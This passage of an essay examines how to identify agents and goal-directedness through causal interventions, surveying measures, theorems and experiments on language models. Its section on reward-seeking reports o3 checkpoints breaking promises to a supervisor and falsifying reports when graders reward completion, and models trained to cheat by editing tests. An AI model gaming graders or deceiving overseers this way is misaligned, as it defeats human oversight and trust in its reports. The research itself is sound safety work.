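So far, each model has come with its variables already sorted into outcomes and mechanisms. Ryan Carey, who had worked with Everitt on earlier causal analyses of agents, was the forum reader who objected that physical systems don't come sorted this way. He also asked what counts as a policy, and which of a policy's causes count as representing the effects of actions. An action can't cause the rule that produced it, so something else, such as an ant's expectations about a battle, has to represent the action's consequences. How accurate do these expectations have to be to count? Carey doubted that such questions have objectively right answers. He thought the definition did more to show how hard it is to identify agents than to show how to identify them.

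Another reader suspected that some mechanisms exist only in the modeller's mind. If nobody can intervene on a mechanism, and the only evidence for it is the outcomes it supposedly produces, the modeller can imagine it to be almost anything. On this view, many mechanism variables are beliefs. In the mouse's graph, the slipperiness of the floor would be a belief about the ice stored in the mouse's brain, and the arrow would run from where the mouse lands to that belief.

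This is less of a problem for the ice itself. Without involving a mouse, the experimenters can push a wooden block to the right a thousand times and count how often it slides back. They can also add more ice. Kenton and colleagues advise modellers that it should be clear how to measure and intervene on every variable, including the mechanisms. Their method therefore doesn't apply to a supposed mechanism that nobody can measure or change. That may exclude many interesting cases, such as a person's deepest preferences.

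Everitt's reply to Carey was the derivation with slot machines, and some numbers show how it works. Suppose a program chooses between a left-hand machine that pays out with probability 0.8 and a right-hand machine that pays out with probability 0.3. In round 1 it chooses at random. In round 2 it stays with the same machine if it won and switches if it lost. Its probability of choosing left in round 2 is

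$$0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.7 = 0.75.$$

If the machines swap their payout rates, this probability falls to $0.5 \times 0.3 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.25$. The arrow from the payout rule to the program's policy represents this change.

The arrow is also terminal, because the payout has no further effects in the model to disconnect. To disconnect the program's choice from the payout, we make both machines pay out with the same probability $c$. The program then chooses left with probability $0.5c + 0.5(1-c) = 0.5$, whatever $c$ is, so it no longer responds to the payout rule. A program that always chooses left would have no arrow even before this change.

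Someone still had to decide what counts as a round, even though nobody had to decide in advance that the program's policy could adapt. If a round of the spinal reflex is one tap on the knee, the reflex stays the same from round to round and has no arrow. If a round is a generation, natural selection changes the reflex between rounds and the arrow appears. Carey's question about what counts as a policy has become a question about timescales, which is easier to answer.

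People can also cause difficulty by changing their policy in the middle of a round. Someone who loses once may immediately adopt a new strategy. An event then affects a mechanism within the same round, and Algorithm 1 returns an error. The modeller can sometimes avoid this by dividing the game into shorter rounds.

### Is agency relative to a frame?

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that whether a system is an agent always depends on a *reference frame*, which is a set of commitments that the observer makes. They start from a common definition that requires an agent to have four properties, and argue that each depends on the frame:

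- **A boundary.** The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which may or may not count as part of the person, depending on what they are doing with it.
- **Being the source of its own actions.** Here they rely on Kenton and colleagues, whose results depend on the choice of causal variables.
- **A goal.** A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 °C can be described as having the goal of setting it to 20 °C.
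- **Adaptation.** A fixed policy gives different outputs for different inputs, so it adapts if any change in output counts, but it doesn't if only a change in the policy counts.

Abel and colleagues present this as a philosophical argument. They do not formally define a frame, offer a proof, or give a rule for choosing a frame, though they mention that Dennett's idea of choosing the most useful description might provide such a rule.

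The argument about goals is weaker once experiments are allowed. Many goals fit a system's behaviour, but Abel and colleagues note that this is a problem for inferring goals without intervention. If we intervene to change what the broken thermostat's output does, the output stays the same, so its mechanism has no incoming arrow and the method assigns it no goal. The thermometer example also doesn't fully support the argument about causal variables. Abel and colleagues say that one plausible choice of variables can reveal an agent where another reveals none, but all three models of the thermometer contain an agent. The example of Mr Jones and his sprinkler supports their claim better.

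The labels vary with the description, as the thermometer and the actor-critic system show. Kagan and colleagues object that this frame-dependence would make agency a property of the observer's perspective rather than an objective feature of a system. Their objection conflates variation between descriptions with the absence of any fact of the matter once the description is fixed. The second doesn't follow from the first, and the experiments count against it. Once we have chosen the boundary, the variables and the interventions, we don't get to decide whether the actor changes its behaviour when the critic does. Similarly, a passenger walking through a train has one speed relative to the train and another relative to the ground, and neither is a matter of opinion.

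The comparison with speed is imperfect because physicists have a formula for converting speeds between frames, while nobody has a general formula of this kind for agents. Jørgensen and colleagues' proof about the actor-critic system shows a conversion in one case, but that conversion works only for interventions that both models can represent. Even a fixed description can leave the answer undetermined if it allows several equilibria. Carey's doubt about whether anything in nature determines which description to use also remains.

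Some philosophers and scientists want the answer to depend on the system itself. Winning (2019), in *The Mechanistic and Normative Structure of Agency*, holds that agents are real relative to a perspective, but not an outside observer's. Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, object that accounts like Kenton and colleagues' model agents from outside, so the result may vary with how much agency the observer assumes. They want a theory of how a system starts its own actions. The mouse experiments don't provide one, since they show that the mouse's rule responds to the cheese but not what happens inside the mouse to make it respond.

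A more modest approach is to try several descriptions and see what stays the same. LuValle, Uthamacumaran and Zenil (2026), in *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation*, treat the boundary between agent and environment as part of the observer's description. They propose, as a future criterion, that what counts as an individual should be robust across plausible boundaries. The thermostat would do badly on this criterion, because it is an agent only if the boundary includes its designers. The mouse adapts to the ice whether or not we include the evolutionary history that gave it the ability to learn.

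## What do tests on trained AI systems show?

Experimenters can easily move a mouse's cheese, but they may not know what a trained AI system's goal is, and they may have to retrain the system before it can respond to a change in what its actions lead to. Many researchers have therefore tried to measure how goal-directed a system is from its behaviour alone.

The measure Orseau and colleagues proposed in 2018 compares two explanations of a system's behaviour: that it is an agent that usually takes the best action for some utility function and occasionally acts at random, or that it is a device that turns inputs into outputs. Simpler explanations start with a higher probability, which the observed behaviour then raises or lowers. If a mouse finds the cheese from fifty different places, "it goes to the cheese" is a much shorter description than a list of fifty routes, so the mouse is probably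 an agent.

### Scoring behaviour

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) scores how goal-directed a system is instead of classifying it as an agent or a device. The score, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), is how much better we can predict the system's decisions by assuming it pursues a given utility than by guessing at random.

Imperfect agents also pursue goals, so the assumption has to make predictions about them too. For every level of expected utility that the system could reach, MEG takes the most random policy that reaches it. It then picks whichever of these policies best predicts the actual behaviour. For a single decision $D$ with $k$ options,

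$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\hat\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\log \hat\pi(D \mid \mathrm{Pa}^D) - \log \tfrac{1}{k}\right],$$

where $\pi$ is the system's policy, $\hat\pi$ ranges over the predicting policies, and $\mathrm{Pa}^D$ is what the system sees before it decides. If there are several decisions, their terms are added up.

Suppose a mouse sees whether the cheese is on the left or the right and heads towards it 80% of the time. The best predicting policy also heads for the cheese with probability 0.8, so its average log-probability is $0.8\log 0.8 + 0.2\log 0.2 = -0.50$. Predicting by coin toss gives $\log 0.5 = -0.69$. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always heads for the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because it is just as predictable, though MacDermott and colleagues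 note that one could give its score a minus sign.

We can apply this score to the real mouse and the clockwork mouse, which both go right when the cheese is usually on the right. Each scores 0.69. If the experimenters move the cheese to the left, the real mouse adapts and still scores 0.69, but so does the clockwork mouse, which now reliably does the worst thing. The two scores differ only if we put both settings into one calculation, so that a single predicting policy has to cover them both:

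| | Cheese usually on the right | Cheese usually on the left | Both settings together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real mouse | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Clockwork mouse | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |

MacDermott and colleagues suggest that computing MEG from the results of interventions might separate true goals from spurious ones, and leave this to future work.

MEG also treats means and ends differently from the method of Kenton and colleagues. A theorem about MEG shows that if a decision can affect a target only through an intermediate variable, the system scores at least as high for the intermediate variable as for the target. On the icy floor, the mouse therefore counts as at least as goal-directed towards its position as towards the cheese. Kenton and colleagues could tell which of these the mouse is after by letting a coin toss, rather than its position, decide whether it gets cheese, but observing the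 mouse without such a change isn't enough to tell.

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in a simulated grid of 4 by 10 squares, with a cliff along the top edge and a wind that sometimes blows the agent towards it. The best policy for reaching a one-square goal scored 37.8. Scores can be this high because they add up over many decisions. When the goal covered two to four squares, the best policy scored only 16.8 to 21.4, since success at an easier task is weaker evidence of trying. When the algorithm could instead choose the utility function that best fitted the policy's behaviour, the scores stayed between 32 and 36, because the policy always went for the nearest goal squares and so looked strongly directed towards those.

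They also tried policies that acted at random some of the time. The score for the world's own reward was 2.4 when 10% of actions were random, 0.2 at 50%, and almost zero at 70%. Even a few random actions probably lower the score so much because MEG's predicting policies make disastrous mistakes less often than harmless ones, whereas these policies made both equally often.

MEG would be hard to apply to a language model. Someone has to choose the variables that the model's behavior might be directed towards, and every deterministic policy gets the maximum score when those variables are its own actions. A language model that always gives the same answer would therefore get the maximum score for goal-directedness towards producing that text.

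MEG doesn't need anyone to separate mechanisms from outcomes. MacDermott and colleagues object that Kenton and colleagues' algorithm finds an agent in the mouse's world only if the modeller's description includes mechanism variables.

### A mouse with no cheese

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective. One of their examples is a mouse in a grid without cheese. No route is better than any other, so MEG is 0 for every mouse, whether it is searching for cheese or wandering. In one variation, a stone wants cheese but can't move. In another, a black hole swallows the mouse whichever way it goes.

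The missing cheese and the black hole are much less of a problem for a test that intervenes, because experimenters can add some cheese or change the grid so that only one direction leads to the black hole.

The method would find no agent in the stone, because the stone does the same thing under every intervention. That is presumably correct, but the method would also find no agent in a mouse that badly wanted cheese and was too weak to move or unable to learn about the ice. An interventional test detects a goal only if the system can also act on it.

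Rajcic and Søgaard also ask how finely a goal should be described. Does the mouse want this piece of cheese or any cheese, and would it settle for cheese tomorrow? Experimenters could test such distinctions, for example by swapping the cheddar for mozzarella. They could also offer white cheese and a yellow brick to Rajcic and Søgaard's other mouse, which searches for cheese but is aware only of looking for something yellow. But there is always another distinction to test, and an experiment can reveal only those that somebody included among the variables. The objection therefore applies to interventional tests too.

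The objection about several agents is also partly right. If two mice compete for cheese, each one's best move depends on the other's decision rule. Mechanised causal graphs can represent this as a loop, but working out what the mice will do becomes exponentially harder as the number of possible decisions grows.

One way to try to avoid these problems is to look inside the system. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two classification tasks, then trained another classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance, and they conclude that networks don't encode goals directly. I think the experiment shows only that this classifier couldn't identify the task from the raw weights. The weights determine all of a network's outputs, so they contain the information, and one could probably recover it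 by running the network on examples from both tasks.

### Able but unwilling

The weak mouse shows why it helps to measure ability separately. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the tendency to use one's capabilities for a given goal. Their score is

$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R] - \mathbb{E}[R_0]}{\mathbb{E}[R_c] - \mathbb{E}[R_0]},$$

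where $R$ is how well the model did, $R_0$ is how well it would have done by acting at random, and $R_c$ is how well it would have done by making full use of its capabilities. A model with poor capabilities can still score 1 if it does its best.

In one task, the model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. It can measure a block as often as it likes, but each measurement has a typical error of 10%. Suppose the blocks are 8, 9 and 10 cm tall. A random pair is 18 cm tall on average, and the best pair is 19 cm. If the model could average 18.9 cm with its measuring skills but actually averages 18.45 cm, it gains 0.45 cm over a random pair out of a possible 0.9 cm, so its score is $0.45/0.9 = 0.5$.

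To find out how tall a tower a model could build, Everitt and colleagues first asked it only to estimate the height of a block and recorded its errors. They then simulated 10,000 towers, each time adding errors of this size to the true heights and choosing the two blocks that seemed tallest.

In another task, models had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In a harder version, they also had to build the towers, while 20% of their actions went wrong at random and irrelevant Wikipedia passages sometimes interrupted them. The hardest version also included the noisy measurements. Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, running each one 30 times per task with three, four and five blocks.

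Most models didn't fully use their capabilities. Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built poor towers without taking any more. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness.

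The score differs from ordinary performance. No model built the two towers perfectly under interruptions, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored very high because they built as well as they had when building was the only task. GPT-4 and GPT-4o built nearly perfectly in that simpler setting but did no better than the others on the larger task, so they scored lower.

The length of the conversation doesn't fully explain the models' shortfall. Everitt and colleagues led the Gemini models through the subtasks one by one in a single long conversation, and the models generally did better than when they had to manage the whole task themselves. Gemini 2.0 Flash built better towers when told to "really go for it" and worse ones when told that its answer didn't matter, but even with encouragement it fell well short of its abilities.

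The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something stable about them. But the score covers only the goal in the prompt. Developers may also have trained a model to keep its answers short, and such a model could seem to make little effort with the blocks even if it pursues that other goal efficiently.

These models are now old, and the score doesn't measure adaptation. A program with a fixed rule to measure every block ten times might score very well. To find out whether a model measures *in order to* build a better tower, one could make the measurements exact and tell the model that they are. If it still measured each block ten times, it would be acting out of habit.

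*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) comes closer to this kind of test. After checking an agent's capabilities, the researchers changed its environment in controlled ways. Its behaviour was robust to changes that left the task equally difficult, but irrelevant cues that looked like goals also affected it, much as the weather misled the clockwork mouse that had a thermometer.

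### Whose wishes does the model follow?

In reinforcement learning, a *grader* is the automated process that scores a model's outputs. If the grader rewards what the developers intended, a model that pursues high scores will behave identically to one that pursues what the developers intended. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and the evaluation organisation Apollo Research tell the two apart by changing what a model believes about the grader.

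The researchers trained models on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers, that describe what the grader and other authorities prefer. The documents never describe how AI models respond to these preferences, since a model might imitate what it read. The researchers didn't put the grader's supposed preferences in the prompt because models tend to recognise this as a test. When they tried it on GPT-5.5, the model wrote the code that users would want because it treated the prompt as a possible trap.

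At first, each set of documents described a single authority. This failed because a model could assume that the authority it was trained to please agreed with the one described. Højmark and colleagues had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership. When it read that EU law favoured a certain coding style, it reasoned that the leadership must support EU law, so it adopted the style. Similarly, a model whose goal is to please users might do what the grader rewards because it assumes that users want the same thing.

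So they set two authorities against each other. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers single quotation marks in code and the leadership prefers double ones, and another copy learns the reverse. If $r_1$ is how often the first copy uses single quotation marks and $r_2$ is how often the second one does, the gap between them is

$$\Delta = \log\frac{r_1}{1-r_1} - \log\frac{r_2}{1-r_2}.$$

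A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model, which they had trained to please the grader, the users or the leadership. The method usually identified the authority each version was trained to please. The exception was the version trained to please users, which slightly favoured the grader in three of four sets of tasks. The researchers think its training was too weak to overcome the original model's leaning towards the grader.

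They then applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the later versions favored the grader more strongly over each of the other authorities. When neither authority was the grader, the gaps changed comparatively little. If the later versions had only become better at absorbing documents, those gaps should have grown too.

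A further experiment was about honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool for editing files, but it couldn't finish its task without the tool. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and the leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the opposite. The table shows how often they broke the promise:

| | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty |
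|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

By the formula, the gap grew from about 0.75 to about 4.2. The late version already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any documents, so the large change came from learning that the grader rewards honesty. A second test, in which the model could succeed only by falsifying reports, showed a similar pattern.

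The safety organisation Redwood Research supplied two models that it had trained on programming tasks, where they learned to cheat by editing the tests. On short tasks, the grader's preference shifted coding style by an average of 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 in the cheating version. For Kimi K2.5, the shift grew from 2 points to 15. The documents didn't mention editing tests, so the cheating versions had apparently learned something more general than how to edit them.

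### How close is this to moving the cheese?

The experiment on o3 resembles a mechanism intervention. What the grader rewards corresponds to where the cheese tends to be, and the model's way of writing code corresponds to its decision rule. Højmark and colleagues announce a change in what the grader rewards and check whether the model writes code differently. They don't change an actual grader, but announcing a change can be enough.

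One difference is that training on the documents alters the model. In Kenton and colleagues' example, the experimenters change the ice but not the mouse. Here, the training that instils the belief also changes the weights that contain the decision rule. Højmark and colleagues point out that their documents only state facts about the authorities, and that the method found the right answer for most models whose aims they knew. But they didn't compare the models' performance on a wide range of unrelated tasks before and after the training.

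The experiment also always changes the leadership's wishes and the grader's together, whereas Algorithm 1 would change the grader's while holding the leadership's fixed. The gap therefore shows which of the two authorities has more influence. The leadership's wishes may still influence a model with a large gap, and an untested authority may matter more than either.

The experiment also does not look for terminal edges. A model might seek high scores for their own sake, or because low scores would lead developers to modify it. Højmark and colleagues count both as reward-seeking. One could apply Kenton and colleagues' first condition by adding documents which state that scores no longer affect training or anything else. If the model still followed the grader's preferences, it would seem to be seeking the score for its own sake. For the second condition, the documents could state that scores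 are now random. A model that writes in a certain style to get a high score should then stop responding to the grader's preferences. Both tests would work only if the model believed the documents, and capable models may learn to recognise implanted beliefs.

The evidence that reward-seeking increases also comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. Still, of the experiments described here, this one comes closest to testing what Kenton and colleagues ask about the mouse. The result is clear for the late version of o3, whose honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader would reward.

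None of these studies applies the full discovery algorithm to a large model. MacDermott and colleagues described that algorithm in 2024 as theoretical rather than practical. Højmark and colleagues labelled in advance the code as the decision and the wishes of a few authorities as the possible goals, but Algorithm 2 is meant to work out those labels.

### What adaptation reveals about a system's world model

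A system that adapts well to many changes must know a good deal about its environment. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that if an agent makes the best decision under a large enough set of changes to its environment, its decisions contain enough information to reconstruct a causal model of everything that affects its utility.

The proof works by finding the points at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose somebody wants to carry an umbrella exactly on the days when it rains, and has to decide without looking outside. It rains on 30% of days, so they leave the umbrella at home. Then a machine starts forcing rain on a randomly chosen fraction $\lambda$ of days. If the person knows $\lambda$, they know that the chance of rain is now $0.3 + 0.7\lambda$, so they should start carrying the umbrella when $\lambda$ passes $2/7$. An observer who doesn't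 know the natural chance of rain can calculate it from this switching point. If the machine instead changes the reading on a barometer, the person's best choice stays the same, so the observer can tell that barometers don't cause rain.

The theorem holds for almost all environments. The exceptions are finely tuned, for example when a variable increases the spread of the outcome without changing its average. If the agent's decisions are slightly worse than the best ones, the reconstructed model is slightly wrong. Richens and Everitt confirmed this in 1,000 randomly generated environments. They also prove the converse, that a good causal model is enough to find good decisions under all these changes.

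However, they assume that the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment. This is true in the umbrella example but not in the mouse example, where the mouse's decision affects where it ends up.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider agents whose actions do affect the environment. Instead of changing the environment, they give the agent many different goals. Each goal is a series of up to $n$ steps, or a choice between such series, and the agent's chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. If $P$ is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, its policy determines an estimate $\hat P$ with

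$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For $P = 0.75$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the error is at most about 0.20 if the agent can handle goals of 11 steps, and about 0.065 if it can handle 101.

To get these estimates, the algorithm offers the agent a choice between two goals that can't both be met. For example, we could tell a robot on the icy floor to try to step right 100 times, and let it choose whether to aim for more than $k$ successes or at most $k$. If each try succeeds with probability 0.75, the robot should choose "more than $k$" when $k$ is 60 and "at most $k$" when $k$ is 90. It should switch when $k$ is around 75, so we can estimate the probability from where it switches.

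Richens and colleagues tested this on an agent in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agent broke the theorem's assumptions, since it failed completely at some goals of every length. The recovered model still had a low average error, which fell as the agent learned to handle longer goals. But agents that care only about the next step don't need a world model, and the environment's transition probabilities can't be recovered from their policies even if they act perfectly.

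These theorems show that a policy contains the information in a world model, but not that the agent uses this information to plan. They also differ in how much the agent must know. To pursue many goals in one environment, an agent needs to know how likely each next state is after each action. To cope with changes in the environment itself, it may also need to know which parts of a state cause which others.

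Richens and colleagues assume that the environment's probabilities never change. So if the environment contains a real mouse that has finished learning, nothing ever makes it change its rule, and the model recovered from the policy would fit the clockwork mouse equally well. The earlier theorem is more helpful for finding agents in a world model. Suppose somebody bets on which way the mouse will go, and still bets as well as possible whenever the experimenters announce that they have permanently moved the cheese. The bets don't affect the mouse, so the theorem can apply, and a causal model reconstructed from the bets would include the mouse's response to the cheese.

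## What must a change of world model preserve for agents to be found again?

Suppose an AI system has a goal concerning the mouse, and its world model represents the mouse correctly, including how the mouse would respond if the cheese moved. The system then adopts a more accurate world model with different variables. To keep its goal, the system has to work out which states of the new model contain the mouse.

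### Translating new states into old ones

De Blanc gives a method for models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the model moves to a new hidden state, and the agent observes something. For each action $x$, the old model has a matrix $T_0^x$ of the probabilities of moving between states. It also has a matrix $A_0$ of the probabilities of each observation in each state. The corresponding matrices in the new model are $T_1^x$ and $A_1$.

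The method looks for a map $\phi$ that turns each new state into a probability distribution over old states. The value of a new state $s$ is then $U(\phi(s))$, the average utility of the old states it might correspond to. There is also a map in the other direction, which de Blanc calls $\phi^{-1}$ although it need not be an exact inverse. A good pair of maps should make the two models' predictions match:

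- $A_0\phi \approx A_1$. If we translate a new state into old ones, the old model predicts roughly the same observations.
- $\phi^{-1}T_0^x\phi \approx T_1^x$. If we translate a new state into old ones, predict the effect of an action there and translate back, we get roughly what the new model predicts directly.

The same should hold with the two models swapped. A program starts with random maps and makes small changes that reduce the total mismatch.

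De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. In the best of ten runs, the program matched the new ends with the old ends, the new second square with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. It matched the new middle square with the old second square with probability 0.503 and the old third with probability 0.496. The agent therefore still wants to stand at the right-hand end, as hoped. If the four old squares had utilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3, the five new ones would have utilities of 0, 1, about 1.5, 2 and 3.

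De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and too slow for large ontologies. It can also swap the two mice. Suppose the old model has one state for the real mouse and another for the clockwork mouse, and the AI can only watch them. Both states lead to the same observations, so a map that swaps the mice scores as well as one that doesn't. De Blanc wants the translation to depend only on a model's structure, not on the names of its states, so the names can't be used to choose between the two maps. An AI whose goal was to feed the real mouse might then feed the clockwork one.

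If the AI can move the cheese permanently, the two states respond differently to that action, so swapping them would increase the mismatch. The method can therefore preserve a difference in how things adapt, but only if the difference shows up under actions the AI itself can take.

### Natural latents

Another approach is to ask which concepts any good model would have to contain. A *latent* is a quantity that a model uses to explain observations but that isn't observed directly, such as the bias of a die. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) imagine two people, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observations $X_1$ and $X_2$ but may explain them with different latents. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent Bob uses.

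The answer is that her latent $\Lambda$ must meet two conditions:

- *Mediation*: once $\Lambda$ is known, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent.
- *Redundancy*: $X_1$ alone is enough to work out $\Lambda$, and so is $X_2$ alone.

Wentworth and Lorell call a latent that meets both conditions a *natural latent*. One of their examples is the temperature of a gas. Any reasonably large chunk of the gas is enough to estimate it, and the details of two distant chunks are roughly independent once the temperature is known. If the agent that switched to quantum physics had defined its goal in terms of temperature rather than moving atoms, it would have been more likely to keep that goal.

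The proof uses the fact that Bob's latent must also make $X_1$ and $X_2$ independent, so it must contain any information they share. By redundancy, both observations contain the value of Alice's latent, so Bob's latent determines it. Conversely, Bob can use $X_1$ itself as his latent, since $X_1$ and $X_2$ are trivially independent once $X_1$ is known. For Alice's latent to be a function of Bob's in this case, $X_1$ must determine it. By the same argument, $X_2$ must also determine it, so only a redundant latent can have the guarantee.

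De Blanc's method needs this kind of guarantee. If Alice's model is the old one and Bob's is the new one, there is a function from new states to the old concept, so a utility defined on that concept still has a value.

The result also holds approximately. Wentworth and Lorell consider two batches of 1,000 flips of a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The same side usually comes up more often in both batches, so seeing one batch leaves only about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority side in the other. The theorem then implies that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits.

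### Is a decision rule a natural latent?

A natural latent doesn't always exist. Suppose a mouse has one of two equally likely decision rules, going right 90% of the time or going right 10% of the time. If $X_1$ and $X_2$ are single moves, they agree 82% of the time. They aren't independent, but neither move determines anything about the other with certainty, so they have no exact natural latent.

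With longer observations, the rule is approximately a natural latent. If $X_1$ and $X_2$ are batches of five moves, the majority direction in a batch gives the wrong rule less than 1% of the time. Once the mouse has finished learning, its moves are also independent given its rule. Wentworth and Lorell give the same argument for a biased die observed in two batches of 500 rolls. A new world model that predicts the same moves and explains why the batches resemble each other must therefore contain the rule in some form.

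But these moves show only what the mouse does under present conditions. The real mouse and the clockwork mouse both always go right, so an observer cannot tell from any batch of moves which of them is on the floor. Nor can the observer tell whether the mouse would follow the cheese, so this fact fails the redundancy condition completely. By the theorem, a new model can then make all the same predictions without containing this fact in any form.

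One could choose observations that reveal more. If the cheese changes sides with the seasons, and $X_1$ and $X_2$ are two whole years, each year shows whether the mouse switches sides too. The switching is then close to a natural latent, but a mouse that responded to temperature instead of the cheese would also switch. To rule this out, $X_1$ and $X_2$ would have to be two batches of experiments in which somebody moves the cheese at random times and leaves it in place long enough for the mouse to learn. How the mouse responds to the cheese is then approximately a natural latent.

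However, the theorem applies only if both models make the same predictions about $X_1$ and $X_2$, which are now the results of interventions. Natural latents can help translate the concept of a mouse that follows cheese only between models that already make the same predictions about what happens when somebody moves the cheese.

### Two signatures

An invented example shows what goes wrong when a new model drops this information. Nora and Paul each sign a form agreeing to take a drug that works with probability 0.8. Nora values the drug working at 1 and its side effects, which occur whether or not it works, at −0.5. The drug is therefore worth $0.8 - 0.5 = 0.3$ to her. If it worked with probability 0.2 and she knew this, it would be worth −0.3 and she would refuse. Paul would still agree, because he signs any form he is given.

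| | Drug works with probability 0.8 | Drug works with probability 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nora | Signs | Refuses |
| Paul | Signs | Signs |

Suppose an AI's utility function gives 1 to a signature like Nora's and 0 to one like Paul's. Whether Nora's signature amounts to consent is a separate question. The AI then adopts a model that groups people by their present behaviour. The drug has always worked with probability 0.8, so Nora and Paul belong to the same group. The Causal Coarsening Theorem doesn't prevent this because the probability 0.2 never occurs in the data.

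The utility function can't be carried over to this model. That would require any two old states that map to the same new state to have the same utility, but here two such states have utilities 1 and 0.

De Blanc's method would still produce a number. If people never change from one type to the other, the mismatch is smallest when $\phi$ translates the merged state as Nora's type or Paul's with probability 0.5 each, so each signature is worth 0.5. This changes what the AI does. Suppose half of all patients are like Nora, and the AI can either take the next patient or give up 0.1 in value to find one like Nora. In the old model, searching gives $1 - 0.1 = 0.9$ and taking the next patient gives 0.5 on average. In the new model, searching gives $0.5 - 0.1 = 0.4$ and taking the next patient gives 0.5, so the AI stops looking for people like Nora.

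Kinney and Watson give an example of the same kind of mistake. In their invented data, people in each smoking group are as likely to die before 50 as after 90. The probability of each outcome is 2.6% for Marlboro smokers, 2.4% for smokers of other brands and 0.1% for non-smokers. A method that groups outcomes by their probabilities therefore treats dying young and dying very old as the same outcome. Kinney and Watson propose merging outcomes only if they have the same utility. This would keep Nora and Paul separate, but it works only if whoever builds the new model knows the utility function and can apply it to the old states.

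*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) studies when an AI's concepts are rich enough to represent a person's values. In the paper's model, a person scores an episode by a weighted sum of its features. The AI's features are rich enough if a linear map turns them into the person's features in a way that fits the person's beliefs about what they observe. Suppose the person's features are whether somebody signed and whether they would have refused a worse drug. Nora's episode is then $(1, 1)$ and Paul's is $(1, 0)$. If the AI's only feature is whether somebody signed, both episodes are represented as 1, and no map, linear or not, can turn 1 into both $(1, 1)$ and $(1, 0)$.

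A model that groups people by how they respond to mechanism interventions would put Nora and Paul in different groups if the interventions included a large enough change. If the interventions only lowered the drug's probability of working to 0.6, the drug would still be worth 0.1 to Nora, and she and Paul would both sign.

### Intervening before or after translating

We can turn this into a general requirement using *causal abstraction*, which studies when two causal models describe the same system at different levels of detail. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald et al., 2017) motivates it with an example about cholesterol. Researchers once treated total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease, but some trials found that raising it increased the disease and others that it reduced it. The paper's explanation is that total cholesterol is the sum of LDL,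 which is harmful, and HDL, which is protective. A diet that raises LDL and a diet that raises HDL by the same amount have the same effect on total cholesterol but opposite effects on heart disease, so raising total cholesterol has no definite effect on the disease.

Their requirement involves two translations. The map $\tau$ translates states of the detailed model into states of the simpler one, and $\omega$ does the same for interventions. If the new world model is the more detailed one, the requirement is

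$$\tau\big(P_{\text{new}}(\,\cdot \mid do(i))\big) = P_{\text{old}}(\,\cdot \mid do(\omega(i)))$$

for every intervention $i$ in a stated set. On the left, we intervene in the new model and translate the result. On the right, we translate the intervention and carry it out in the old model. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, describe these as two routes that must lead to the same place, and *Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces* (2024) puts it as the requirement that interventions and transformations commute.

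Rubenstein and colleagues also require every intervention in the simpler model to have at least one counterpart in the detailed one. If one intervention can be added on top of another in the detailed model, the same must be true of their translations. Otherwise, doing nothing in one model could correspond to intervening in the other.

Beckers and Halpern object that this is still too permissive. Suppose that in one room a switch controls a lamp, and the only permitted intervention is to flip the switch. In another room the switch and the lamp are unconnected, and the only permitted intervention sets both to on or both to off. Each room counts as a transformation of the other, although only the first has a causal link. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) gives a similar example in which a causal relationship disappears from the simpler model and the requirement still holds. One remedy Beckers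 and Halpern propose is to derive $\omega$ from $\tau$, so that nobody can choose a convenient but misleading match between interventions.

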